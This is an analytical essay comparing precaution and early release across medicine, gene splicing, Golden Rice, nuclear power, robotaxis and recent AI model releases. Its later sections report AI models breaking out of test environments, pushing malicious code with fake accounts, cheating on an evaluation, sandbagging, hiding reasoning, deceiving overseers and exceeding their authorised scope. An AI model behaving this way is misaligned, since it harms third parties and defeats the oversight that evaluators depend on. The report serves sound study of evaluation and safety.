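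The expected harm from a decision on whether to approve a drug is the sum of two terms. The first is the chance that the drug is useless, multiplied by the chance of approving it anyway and by the harm it does. The second is the chance that the drug works, multiplied by the chance of rejecting it and by the harm patients suffer without it.

They took the harms from American data on the burden of each disease. In the 2015 version of their paper, the best limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, and 1.2% for prostate cancer. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) presented the work as showing that the FDA is "far too conservative", which is right about pancreatic cancer but wrong about prostate cancer.

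The history of medicines supports requiring companies to assess AI before release, though enough of Peltzman's estimate survives his critics' objections to show that stricter testing has drawbacks. The comparison with AI breaks down because a general-purpose model can't be tested in the same way. A drug company can give half of 2,000 patients a placebo and count how many in each group get better. The disease also helps determine how much risk is acceptable, and a bad drug harms only the people who take it. A general-purpose model has no single use by which to set that limit, and it can harm people who don't use it.

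### The gene-splicing moratorium

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined the DNA of a monkey virus to genes from a common gut bacterium. Other scientists soon found ways to use bacteria to copy DNA from almost any organism. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that people feared harmless bacteria might become resistant to antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer, and then escape.

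In July 1974 Berg and others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on some kinds of experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the ban covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but all complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

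About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. They had very little data. They decided, over some loud objections, that the work should resume under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

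Researchers then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special permission. Berg wrote that laboratories had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that the people who had seen no danger were right.

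This was a false alarm, but the precautions seem to have done little harm. The moratorium lasted seven months. The rules lasted longer and were sometimes a nuisance. In 1978, a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, a start-up, built the gene from chemicals instead, which was subject to looser rules, and made human insulin in bacteria that summer. The FDA approved it in 1982. Diabetics had insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime, so even a delay of a year or two would have caused few deaths. Berg says useful products arrived later than scientists had predicted, mostly because manipulating genes turned out to be hard.

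Berg thinks the 1974 moratorium earned the public's trust. The scientists raised the alarm themselves and let reporters watch them argue, and Congress never passed a restrictive law. But this is his judgement, and it can't be checked against a case where scientists didn't pause. The scientists' letter had also helped to frighten the politicians. Cambridge, the Massachusetts city where Gilbert worked, imposed its own moratorium in 1976. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes how Berg faced the question of whether he regretted speaking out, given the pause, the outcry and the threats of regulation that followed. But if he had kept quiet, people might have learned about tumour viruses in gut bacteria from a newspaper, and the outcome could have been much worse.

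This case supports both early assessment and learning from experience, since the scientists began with strict rules and loosened them as evidence came in. Berg himself doubted that the method would work for later disputes, which involve more economic self-interest and deeper conflicts over values. AI involves a great deal of both. The scientists who stopped in 1974 were mostly academics who could publish a year later and were not preparing to sell shares in a company.

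Unlike AI, gene-splicing experiments did not become more capable each year, so ten safe years were good evidence about the eleventh. People disagree about whether a safe record with AI is good evidence about later years.

### Golden Rice

Farmers have made much less use of Golden Rice, which was developed with the same techniques. Its extra genes make the grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. According to *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014), a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype of the rice in 1999, but by 2026 no country was growing it commercially.

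Greenpeace and other opponents argued that the rice might make malnutrition worse and would lead to other engineered crops. Food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United States and the Philippines have approved it. The Philippines also allowed farmers to plant it in 2021, but an appeal court revoked the permit in April 2024. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about its effects on the environment. The Rio Declaration uses the same phrase, but only about threats of serious or irreversible damage.

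Wesseler and Zilberman estimated that India lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. They used the pessimistic version of an earlier forecast of the rice's health benefits and assumed that farmers could have started planting it in 2002. They also calculated that the Indian government must have been acting as if the rice carried hidden costs of about $199 million a year, and treated this figure as a measure of the opposition's power. That calculation assumes the government held the rice up, so it doesn't work if the rice wasn't ready and the government had no decision to make.

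The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover say that neither activists nor regulators were to blame for the delay to Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to provide vitamin A. In *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, Washington University in St. Louis' account of their 2016 study, Stone says the rice had done poorly in test plots and nobody had yet submitted it to the Philippine regulator. Activists had wrecked one small plot out of many. He and Glover later found that many families with vitamin A-deficient children had no land for growing rice, according to the university's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). The Philippines had meanwhile halved childhood vitamin A deficiency with ordinary nutrition programmes.

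Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation was one reason the rice wasn't ready. Because regulators approve each genetic change separately, breeders had to choose one altered plant and cross it slowly into local varieties instead of altering many varieties at once. They also pointed out that other remedies had not solved the problem in India. This is a good answer, but it doesn't establish how many years the breeders would have saved.

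The length of a delay matters a great deal. *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (Olvera, 2026) estimates that delaying Golden Rice killed about 106,000 children in eleven countries between 2006 and 2024, and its full calculation is published so that anyone can change it. India accounts for about 79,000 of the deaths, assuming planting there could have begun in 2009. The model assumes that 65% of the beta-carotene survives storage, though Olvera also lists a measurement of about 13% after ten weeks. These are the results for India when one assumption changes at a time.

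| Change to Olvera's model | Estimated child deaths in India, 2006–2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 79,000 |
| The body converts beta-carotene at the World Health Organization's general rate for plants | 40,000 |
| 13% of the beta-carotene survives storage | 30,000 |
| Planting could have begun in 2014 | 27,000 |
| Planting could have begun in 2019 | 4,400 |

The last figure is so low because farmers take up a new seed slowly and the model stops in 2024. It is easier to estimate the most harm the court ruling could cause. By Olvera's figures, Golden Rice would prevent about 130 deaths a year even if every Philippine farmer grew it.

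Even so, 4,400 is a lot of children to lose over a danger that nobody has found, and Golden Rice is probably the best historical evidence for people who think caution kills. The Philippine system doesn't block every engineered crop, however. ISAAA, a group that promotes such crops, reports in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) that another engineered rice, with extra iron and zinc, was approved for planting in April 2026.

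Some differences between AI and Golden Rice favour deploying sooner, and others favour assessing risks first. Vitamin A capsules could replace some of what Golden Rice would have done, while nothing may replace a cure that a stronger model could have found. But AI has been involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, and Golden Rice caused nothing comparable. Investors also stand to lose a fortune if AI is held back, which was not true of the rice.

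### How often alarms have been false

For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which regulators were said to have acted against a danger that turned out to be minor or imaginary. They found 88 and, after checking each one, accepted only four: a blight of American corn, the swine flu of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, and the effect of irradiated food on consumers.

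Of the other 84, some were real risks and others remained unsettled. In some cases regulators had never acted, so there was no false alarm to count. Daniel Castro's example, the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole, belongs in this group because nobody stopped the collider.

Hansen and his colleagues concluded that worry about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution, which goes further than their evidence. They measured how often critics were right about the cases they complained of, not how often regulators are wrong. A useful product that was never invented because of a rule would not have been on the list. They also counted unsettled cases in the regulators' favor, and Tickner was not neutral, having co-edited the book that came out of the Wingspread meeting. Counting four false alarms also does not measure how much harm each one did, and one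 long false alarm over a valuable technology could do more damage than dozens over sweeteners. The review is a good reason to check any list of supposed false alarms before believing it, but it doesn't provide the false-alarm rate that a calculation for AI needs.

### Chernobyl and the reactors that nobody built

Engineers knew about part of the danger at Chernobyl before the accident. In 1983, a test on a reactor of the same design in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods, which should reduce a reactor's power, could briefly raise it. The designers did not fix the fault in time, and the Soviet authorities kept running the reactors. On 26 April 1986, the Chernobyl reactor exploded when operators tried to shut it down during what Corey Hinderstein (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment calls a routine safety exercise.

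Radiation from the Chernobyl accident had killed fewer than 50 people by mid-2005 and could eventually kill up to 4,000, according to WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005). Some other estimates are higher. Makarin, Qian and Wang argue in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (2024) that far more life was lost because the world built fewer reactors after the accident.

Before Chernobyl, the number of working reactors in the average democracy with nuclear power grew by about one a year. After the accident, growth immediately fell to less than one every two years, and later to almost nothing. Makarin and colleagues extended the earlier trend and estimated that there would otherwise have been 389 more plants, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. The researchers then used satellite measurements to estimate how much air pollution each plant would have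 prevented, and a standard formula to convert that pollution into years of life lost, which totaled 318 million. If each of the 4,000 victims in WHO's estimate lost 40 years, the radiation took 160,000 years of life, about one two-thousandth as much.

Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the total literally. The world had only 363 reactors in 1985, and their trend implies that without Chernobyl it would have built more than that many again. American utilities ordered their last reactor for decades in 1978, eight years before Chernobyl, and plants kept opening into the 1980s only because they took so long to build. The headline of Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* rejects the whole explanation. Makarin and colleagues also could not subtract the accidents that the extra reactors might have had. But even if Chernobyl prevented only a tenth of the missing plants,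 the loss would still be about 32 million years of life, or 200 times the loss from radiation.

Fossil-fuel interests helped turn frightened voters against nuclear power. American fossil-fuel companies raised their campaign donations by about 40% relative to other firms in the election cycle around the accident, and politicians who took their money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to make many more speeches against it. Anyone who stands to gain from a setback for AI could use an accident in the same way. Because there were no new reactors, utilities kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and older reactors have more accidents.

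Reactor shutdowns give clearer evidence than plants that were never built, because the reactors already existed. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan turned off all its reactors within about 14 months and burned imported fuel instead, which raised electricity prices most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. In a 2019 paper, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these regional differences to estimate how much people cut back on heating and how many died of cold. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths by 2014 in cities with 28% of Japan's population. The evacuation had killed about as many people, and nobody had at that time attributed a death directly to the radiation.

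Germany closed about half of its reactors after Fukushima. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a statistical model on hourly records to predict which power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and gas replaced much of the lost nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues report that Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated the damage, mostly from dirtier air, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

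One accident can therefore take away much of a technology's benefit and hurt careful companies as well as careless ones. American and British reactors did not share the Soviet design, yet their builders lost business too. This strongly supports Stuart Russell's side, and common standards that bind even the least careful company. Steven Pinker can fairly reply that the reaction to the accident did most of the damage. The loss also isn't permanent, as the headline of Isachenkov (2026), *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*, shows, but four decades is a long delay.

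AI may be harder to give up than nuclear power. Voters could reject reactors without missing anything because coal plants supply the same electricity, but people who use a chatbot at work every day would notice a ban the same day. A reactor also takes years and billions of dollars to build, so a short scare can drive away its investors, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. But the damage from even the worst reactor accident stays mostly in one region, and nobody can promise that harm from a superintelligence would.

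### Automated cars

An accident involving a driverless car ruined one company, while its main rival kept growing. Driverless cars are also the subject of the best-known calculation in favour of releasing a system before it is nearly perfect. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compares a country that allows automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with one that waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the hundreds of futures they simulated, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

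Crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, so making every car 10% safer would prevent about 4,000 deaths a year. Waiting ten years for something better would mean about 40,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves also assumed that automated cars would improve with use, which would make waiting even deadlier. But their conclusion requires the public to tolerate about 36,000 deaths a year in automated cars, which would be hard to accept after Chernobyl.

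Actual deployment was more gradual than this choice suggests. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, tested its cars for years with a person behind the wheel, then opened the service to passengers one city at a time. In 2025 its researchers compared 56.7 million miles without a driver to human driving in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. By June of that year, the cars had covered about 96 million miles without a driver, and the reduction was 91%. If these figures are right, the cars on the road are well past RAND's 75% mark. Nobody knows when they passed the 10% mark, so the number of people who died because Waymo expanded slowly is also unknown.

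Human drivers' crash rates are a fairly good estimate of what would have happened if people had been driving instead, though the company made the comparison itself and had to adjust for minor crashes that people never report. The comparison doesn't yet show much about deaths. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each person killed. Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers.

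Cruise, owned by General Motors, moved faster and did worse. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. At the end of 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending about $10 billion on it.

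Waymo kept expanding, though it has had safety problems too. In December 2025 it recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses, and in January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Cruise's accident didn't hold Waymo back the way Chernobyl held back the builders of Western reactors after 1986. Regulators issued permits to each company separately, and Waymo had published figures that anyone could compare with those for human drivers. Cruise's attempt to hide part of what happened seems to have hurt Cruise at least as much as the crash did.

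This record favours staged release over both early release and long delay. A developer could follow most of the same process for a model that answers medical questions or drafts contracts, including the comparison with people doing the same job. Car crashes happen one at a time and often enough to count, so a company can learn its failure rate while the harm is small. Developers can't do this for the dangers that frighten Amodei, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic, because the first case could kill more people than a century of car crashes.

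## Whether AI's dangers can be found before release

Some dangers of AI are too large to learn about through accidents, so developers have to look for them before release. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year, and that testers could therefore miss dangerous abilities.

The "evaluation gap" is the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in the real world. Part of it comes from tests that measure the wrong thing. On a multiple-choice exam, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut that would be useless in a laboratory, so its score is too high. Scores can also be too low, because models in some experiments have done worse on tests than they could, which researchers call sandbagging.

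An accurate test score can still be a poor guide to how a model treats its users. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Testers also cannot anticipate everything people will ask. Rewording a harmful request has sometimes been enough to get past a model's safety training.

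Companies also use red teams, groups that attack a system to expose its faults. A red team's findings depend on its members, their tools and how many attempts they make, so the risk may still be high even if the team finds nothing.

Governments therefore face a version of Collingridge's dilemma, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Rules made early may not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. Companies face the same problem with much less time. In 2025 several of them, including Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out a biological danger.

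### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a paragraph of English well enough to pass for human writing at a glance. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied the versions already public. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. By that measure, releasing the full model added very little danger. They had also found no strong evidence of misuse.

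The full model arrived almost nine months late, but researchers could use the smaller versions in the meantime, so they probably lost little. The benefit of the delay is less clear, because the lack of known misuse could mean that the model was too weak to do much damage, that the staged release worked, or that nobody recognised the fake text.

The later release of the full GPT-2 model offers a partial comparison. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing, and OpenAI made its version free to download that November. No obvious surge of propaganda written with GPT-2 followed either release, which suggests that the model was too weak. The alarm was probably false, though it did little harm. The students' copy also shows that a company can hold a model back only briefly once others know it can be built.

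### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Selected organisations could use it to find and fix security flaws in software under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

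Most customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this class, and some of their requests still go to a weaker one. This hurts security researchers when their legitimate questions are among those requests.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic had been right about at least part of the danger. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

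Epoch's estimate also gives a rough idea of how much time a restriction could give defenders. If rivals had stayed on the trend, defenders would have had about seven months before attackers could get the same ability elsewhere, and Anthropic kept its own model off general sale for about two of those months. But rivals moved faster, and by the start of September OpenAI had a model that it considered capable of attacking well-protected systems without human guidance.

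Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented. To find out, we would need to compare the number of break-ins at Anthropic's partners with the number at similar organisations that had no access to the model. Even that comparison could mislead, because the partners were presumably better defended to begin with.

### OpenAI's Astra models

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the higher of the two capability levels in its safety policy, in its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would extend testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

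OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

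Part of the delay was in training. OpenAI had already paused some large training runs for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

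Astra did better than its predecessor on most of OpenAI's safety tests, with one important exception.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden hacking help when users try to get around its rules | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, with safeguards off | 56% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
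| Leaves incriminating information out of its written reasoning | Less often | More often |

The fall from 56% to zero is impressive, but OpenAI based that test on the evaluation that had gone wrong at Hugging Face. The result shows that Astra avoided a fault the company already knew about, but it is weaker evidence about faults nobody has seen. Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to warn that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

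OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to hacking. Outsiders don't know how often this happens, so they can't weigh the interruptions against the attacks the safeguards prevent.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, carried on that August when OpenAI paused some work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Comparing the two companies' later accidents may not show whether the pause made OpenAI safer, because the companies also had different models and safeguards.

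On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was highly deceptive and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and the other of reporting its actions.

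This is the clearest case among these of a test stopping a release, but the delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, so customers who would have had the 6.1 model in October waited between two and a half and seven weeks for a newer one. OpenAI did not drop the whole 6.1 generation. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra.

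It's less clear that the successor was much safer. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had counted against the 6.1 model. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have been willing to accept more of it. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same test to tell which.

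Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argued that similar safety scores from one model to the next mean OpenAI is losing ground on safety, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the problems to become harder as models improve. If he is right, a developer would have to improve its tests with every new model just to know as much about that model's dangers as it did about the last one's.

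OpenAI's tests gave it good reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but they can't show how much harm that prevented. Had the model been released, its faults might have caused a serious accident, or they might only have annoyed some programmers until OpenAI fixed them.

### Faults that testers missed

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

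In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update had done well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery, so it released the update based on the good results.

Testers had noticed something before release, and OpenAI gave it too little weight. Part of the evidence was also misleading because people like being flattered, so a trial that asks users which version they prefer will favour flattery, the fault it ought to catch. OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the other results look good.

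The quick withdrawal supports the case for learning through use, but OpenAI could not withdraw the advice people had already taken from the faulty version.

A company can also misjudge evidence about a danger it is already watching. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. AI's ability to speed up research is unusually hard to test because it shows up in a whole company's progress over several months, which many other things also affect.

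Testers make ordinary mistakes too. On 22 September 2026, almost three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's results on a test of medical answers because it had set up the test incorrectly.

We can't calculate a miss rate from these cases because we don't know how many dangerous faults each model had at release, including those nobody has found yet. News reports are also more likely to cover faults that users can see, such as flattery, than a slight tendency to give bad advice that nobody ever traces to the model.

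### When the test does the damage

Looking for dangers can also cause harm. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

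In July, during a hacking test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that the accident caused no real-world harm. The institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during its tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest involved Mythos 5.

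On another occasion, AISI accidentally set a model a hacking test that was impossible to solve. AISI said the model tried so persistently to cheat that it attacked the institute's own testing systems from outside and set off a security alert. No information leaked.

Tests of dangerous abilities are risky because testers often turn off a model's safeguards, give it an attacker's tools and tell it to attack something, in order to learn the most it can do. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the model was more dangerous during the assessment than it would have been with an ordinary customer.

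But without the tests, fewer people would have known about these tendencies. Customers also give agents long tasks and internet access, so some would presumably have found the same recklessness later and on a larger scale. Developers learned of it from break-ins that did little damage. The incidents are a stronger argument against careless testing than against testing itself, and any harm a test does should be weighed against its benefits.

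An accident can also interrupt testing. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the end of September. During that pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level. AISI could still run less risky tests, but its most demanding ones were suspended when the government had the most reason to want them.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes the institute made before resuming testing. It tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so a more isolated test is safer but less like a real attack.

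### Models that suspect a test

An artificial test is also easier for a model to recognise, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Similarly, a person taking a driving test will probably keep to the speed limit, so the examiner learns little about how they drive alone.

AISI described tests of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend), which might have affected the results.

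A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *a* of cases and misbehaves at rate *m* when it does. When it suspects nothing, it misbehaves at rate *u*, which is also its rate in ordinary use. The rate that testers observe is

*am* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

If *a* is 96% and the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious, testers see only 4% of the true rate. A model that misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks would do so in 0.2% of tests. If suspicion didn't affect the model's behavior, a measured rate of 0.2% would be accurate.

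Testers could look separately at the cases in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. But 1,000 tests would include only about 40 such cases. A model that misbehaves 5% of the time would do so in about two of them, and testers could easily see none by chance. The model might also suspect a test without writing that down.

AISI's figure means that good test results are weaker evidence than they appear, though nobody has measured how much weaker. It doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A model can consider that something may be a test without believing it, and a well-behaved model could notice every test and still act the same way outside one.

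Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2 had used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement if it carries over to ordinary use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic had both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They had already disagreed about whether an earlier improvement of this kind came from better training or from newer models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

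Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. A model that treats the people in a test as imaginary may treat attacking them as harmless, so a developer could dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation as play-acting. Researchers could examine that excuse using AISI's July incident, because the people involved were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

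If the model had sincerely believed that nobody was real, testers could perhaps have corrected that factual mistake by giving it better information. Its answers to the direct questions suggest that this wouldn't be enough. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, since a model in ordinary use could also persuade itself that it is in a simulation.

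Testers know about these suspicions mainly because current models write out much of their reasoning before they act. This written reasoning is becoming a less reliable source. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let people catch a model misbehaving and found many weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI had found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, which could underperform on tests without being caught when researchers instructed it to.

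The instruction matters because following an order to hide an ability is quite different from choosing to hide one. But the result means that testers can't count on catching a model that deliberately underperforms, so a low score is less reliable evidence that the model is weak.

### Measuring ability and predicting behaviour

Tests are best at showing that a model can do something. If a model builds a working attack on a well-protected system, it has that ability, whether or not it suspected it was being tested. This is why OpenAI could be fairly confident that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and why Epoch could confirm part of Anthropic's judgement about Mythos Preview from outside the company.

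A failed attempt proves much less, because a better prompt, more computing time or better tools might have produced a success. Tests therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do. Google DeepMind's earlier alert level is meant to allow for this.

Testers can also measure how hard it is to get around a safeguard, at least for the methods they try. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reported that the institute's testers took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a later model, roughly 40 times as long. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers can use such figures to see whether their protections are improving, but a criminal with several weeks would still get past them.

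A model's behaviour in use is much harder to predict because it depends on who is using the model, what they want, and long sequences of events that testers did not set up. The warmer models, GPT-4o and Mythos 5 all misbehaved in ways that depended on the situation.

OpenAI's simulation of 54,000 internal tasks is one of the better attempts to find dangers before release, because the tasks resembled its staff's actual work. If a fault never appeared in that many independent tasks, testers could be 95% confident that its rate was below about one in 18,000 for similar work. At a hundred million tasks a week, a fault that rare could still appear more than 5,000 times a week. The estimate also would not cover teenagers asking for advice or criminals, because their uses differ from the staff's work.

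## How long it is worth waiting for more safety

Delaying a system's release gives testers more time to find rarer faults and researchers more time to fix them, but people go without the system's benefits in the meantime. Several economists and a philosopher have built models of this trade-off. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into these models, so a company can't use them to set a launch date, but it can use them to work out which numbers it most needs to know.

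### Option value

Waiting can be the better choice even when acting now would do more good than harm on average. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made this argument about natural resources. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explained it using a tract of land that a government can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the future value of the wild land will not be known until the start of the second period.

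A government that develops the land now has to live with the result. One that preserves it can look at the new information and then choose the better use. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, had ignored this and simply picked the use with the better average. Write *B*₀ for the later benefit of preserving the land and *B*₁ for the later benefit of developing it, and let E stand for an average over everything that might happen. The analysts had left out

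E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]).

This difference is the option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The option value can't be negative, because a government can ignore information that turns out to be useless.

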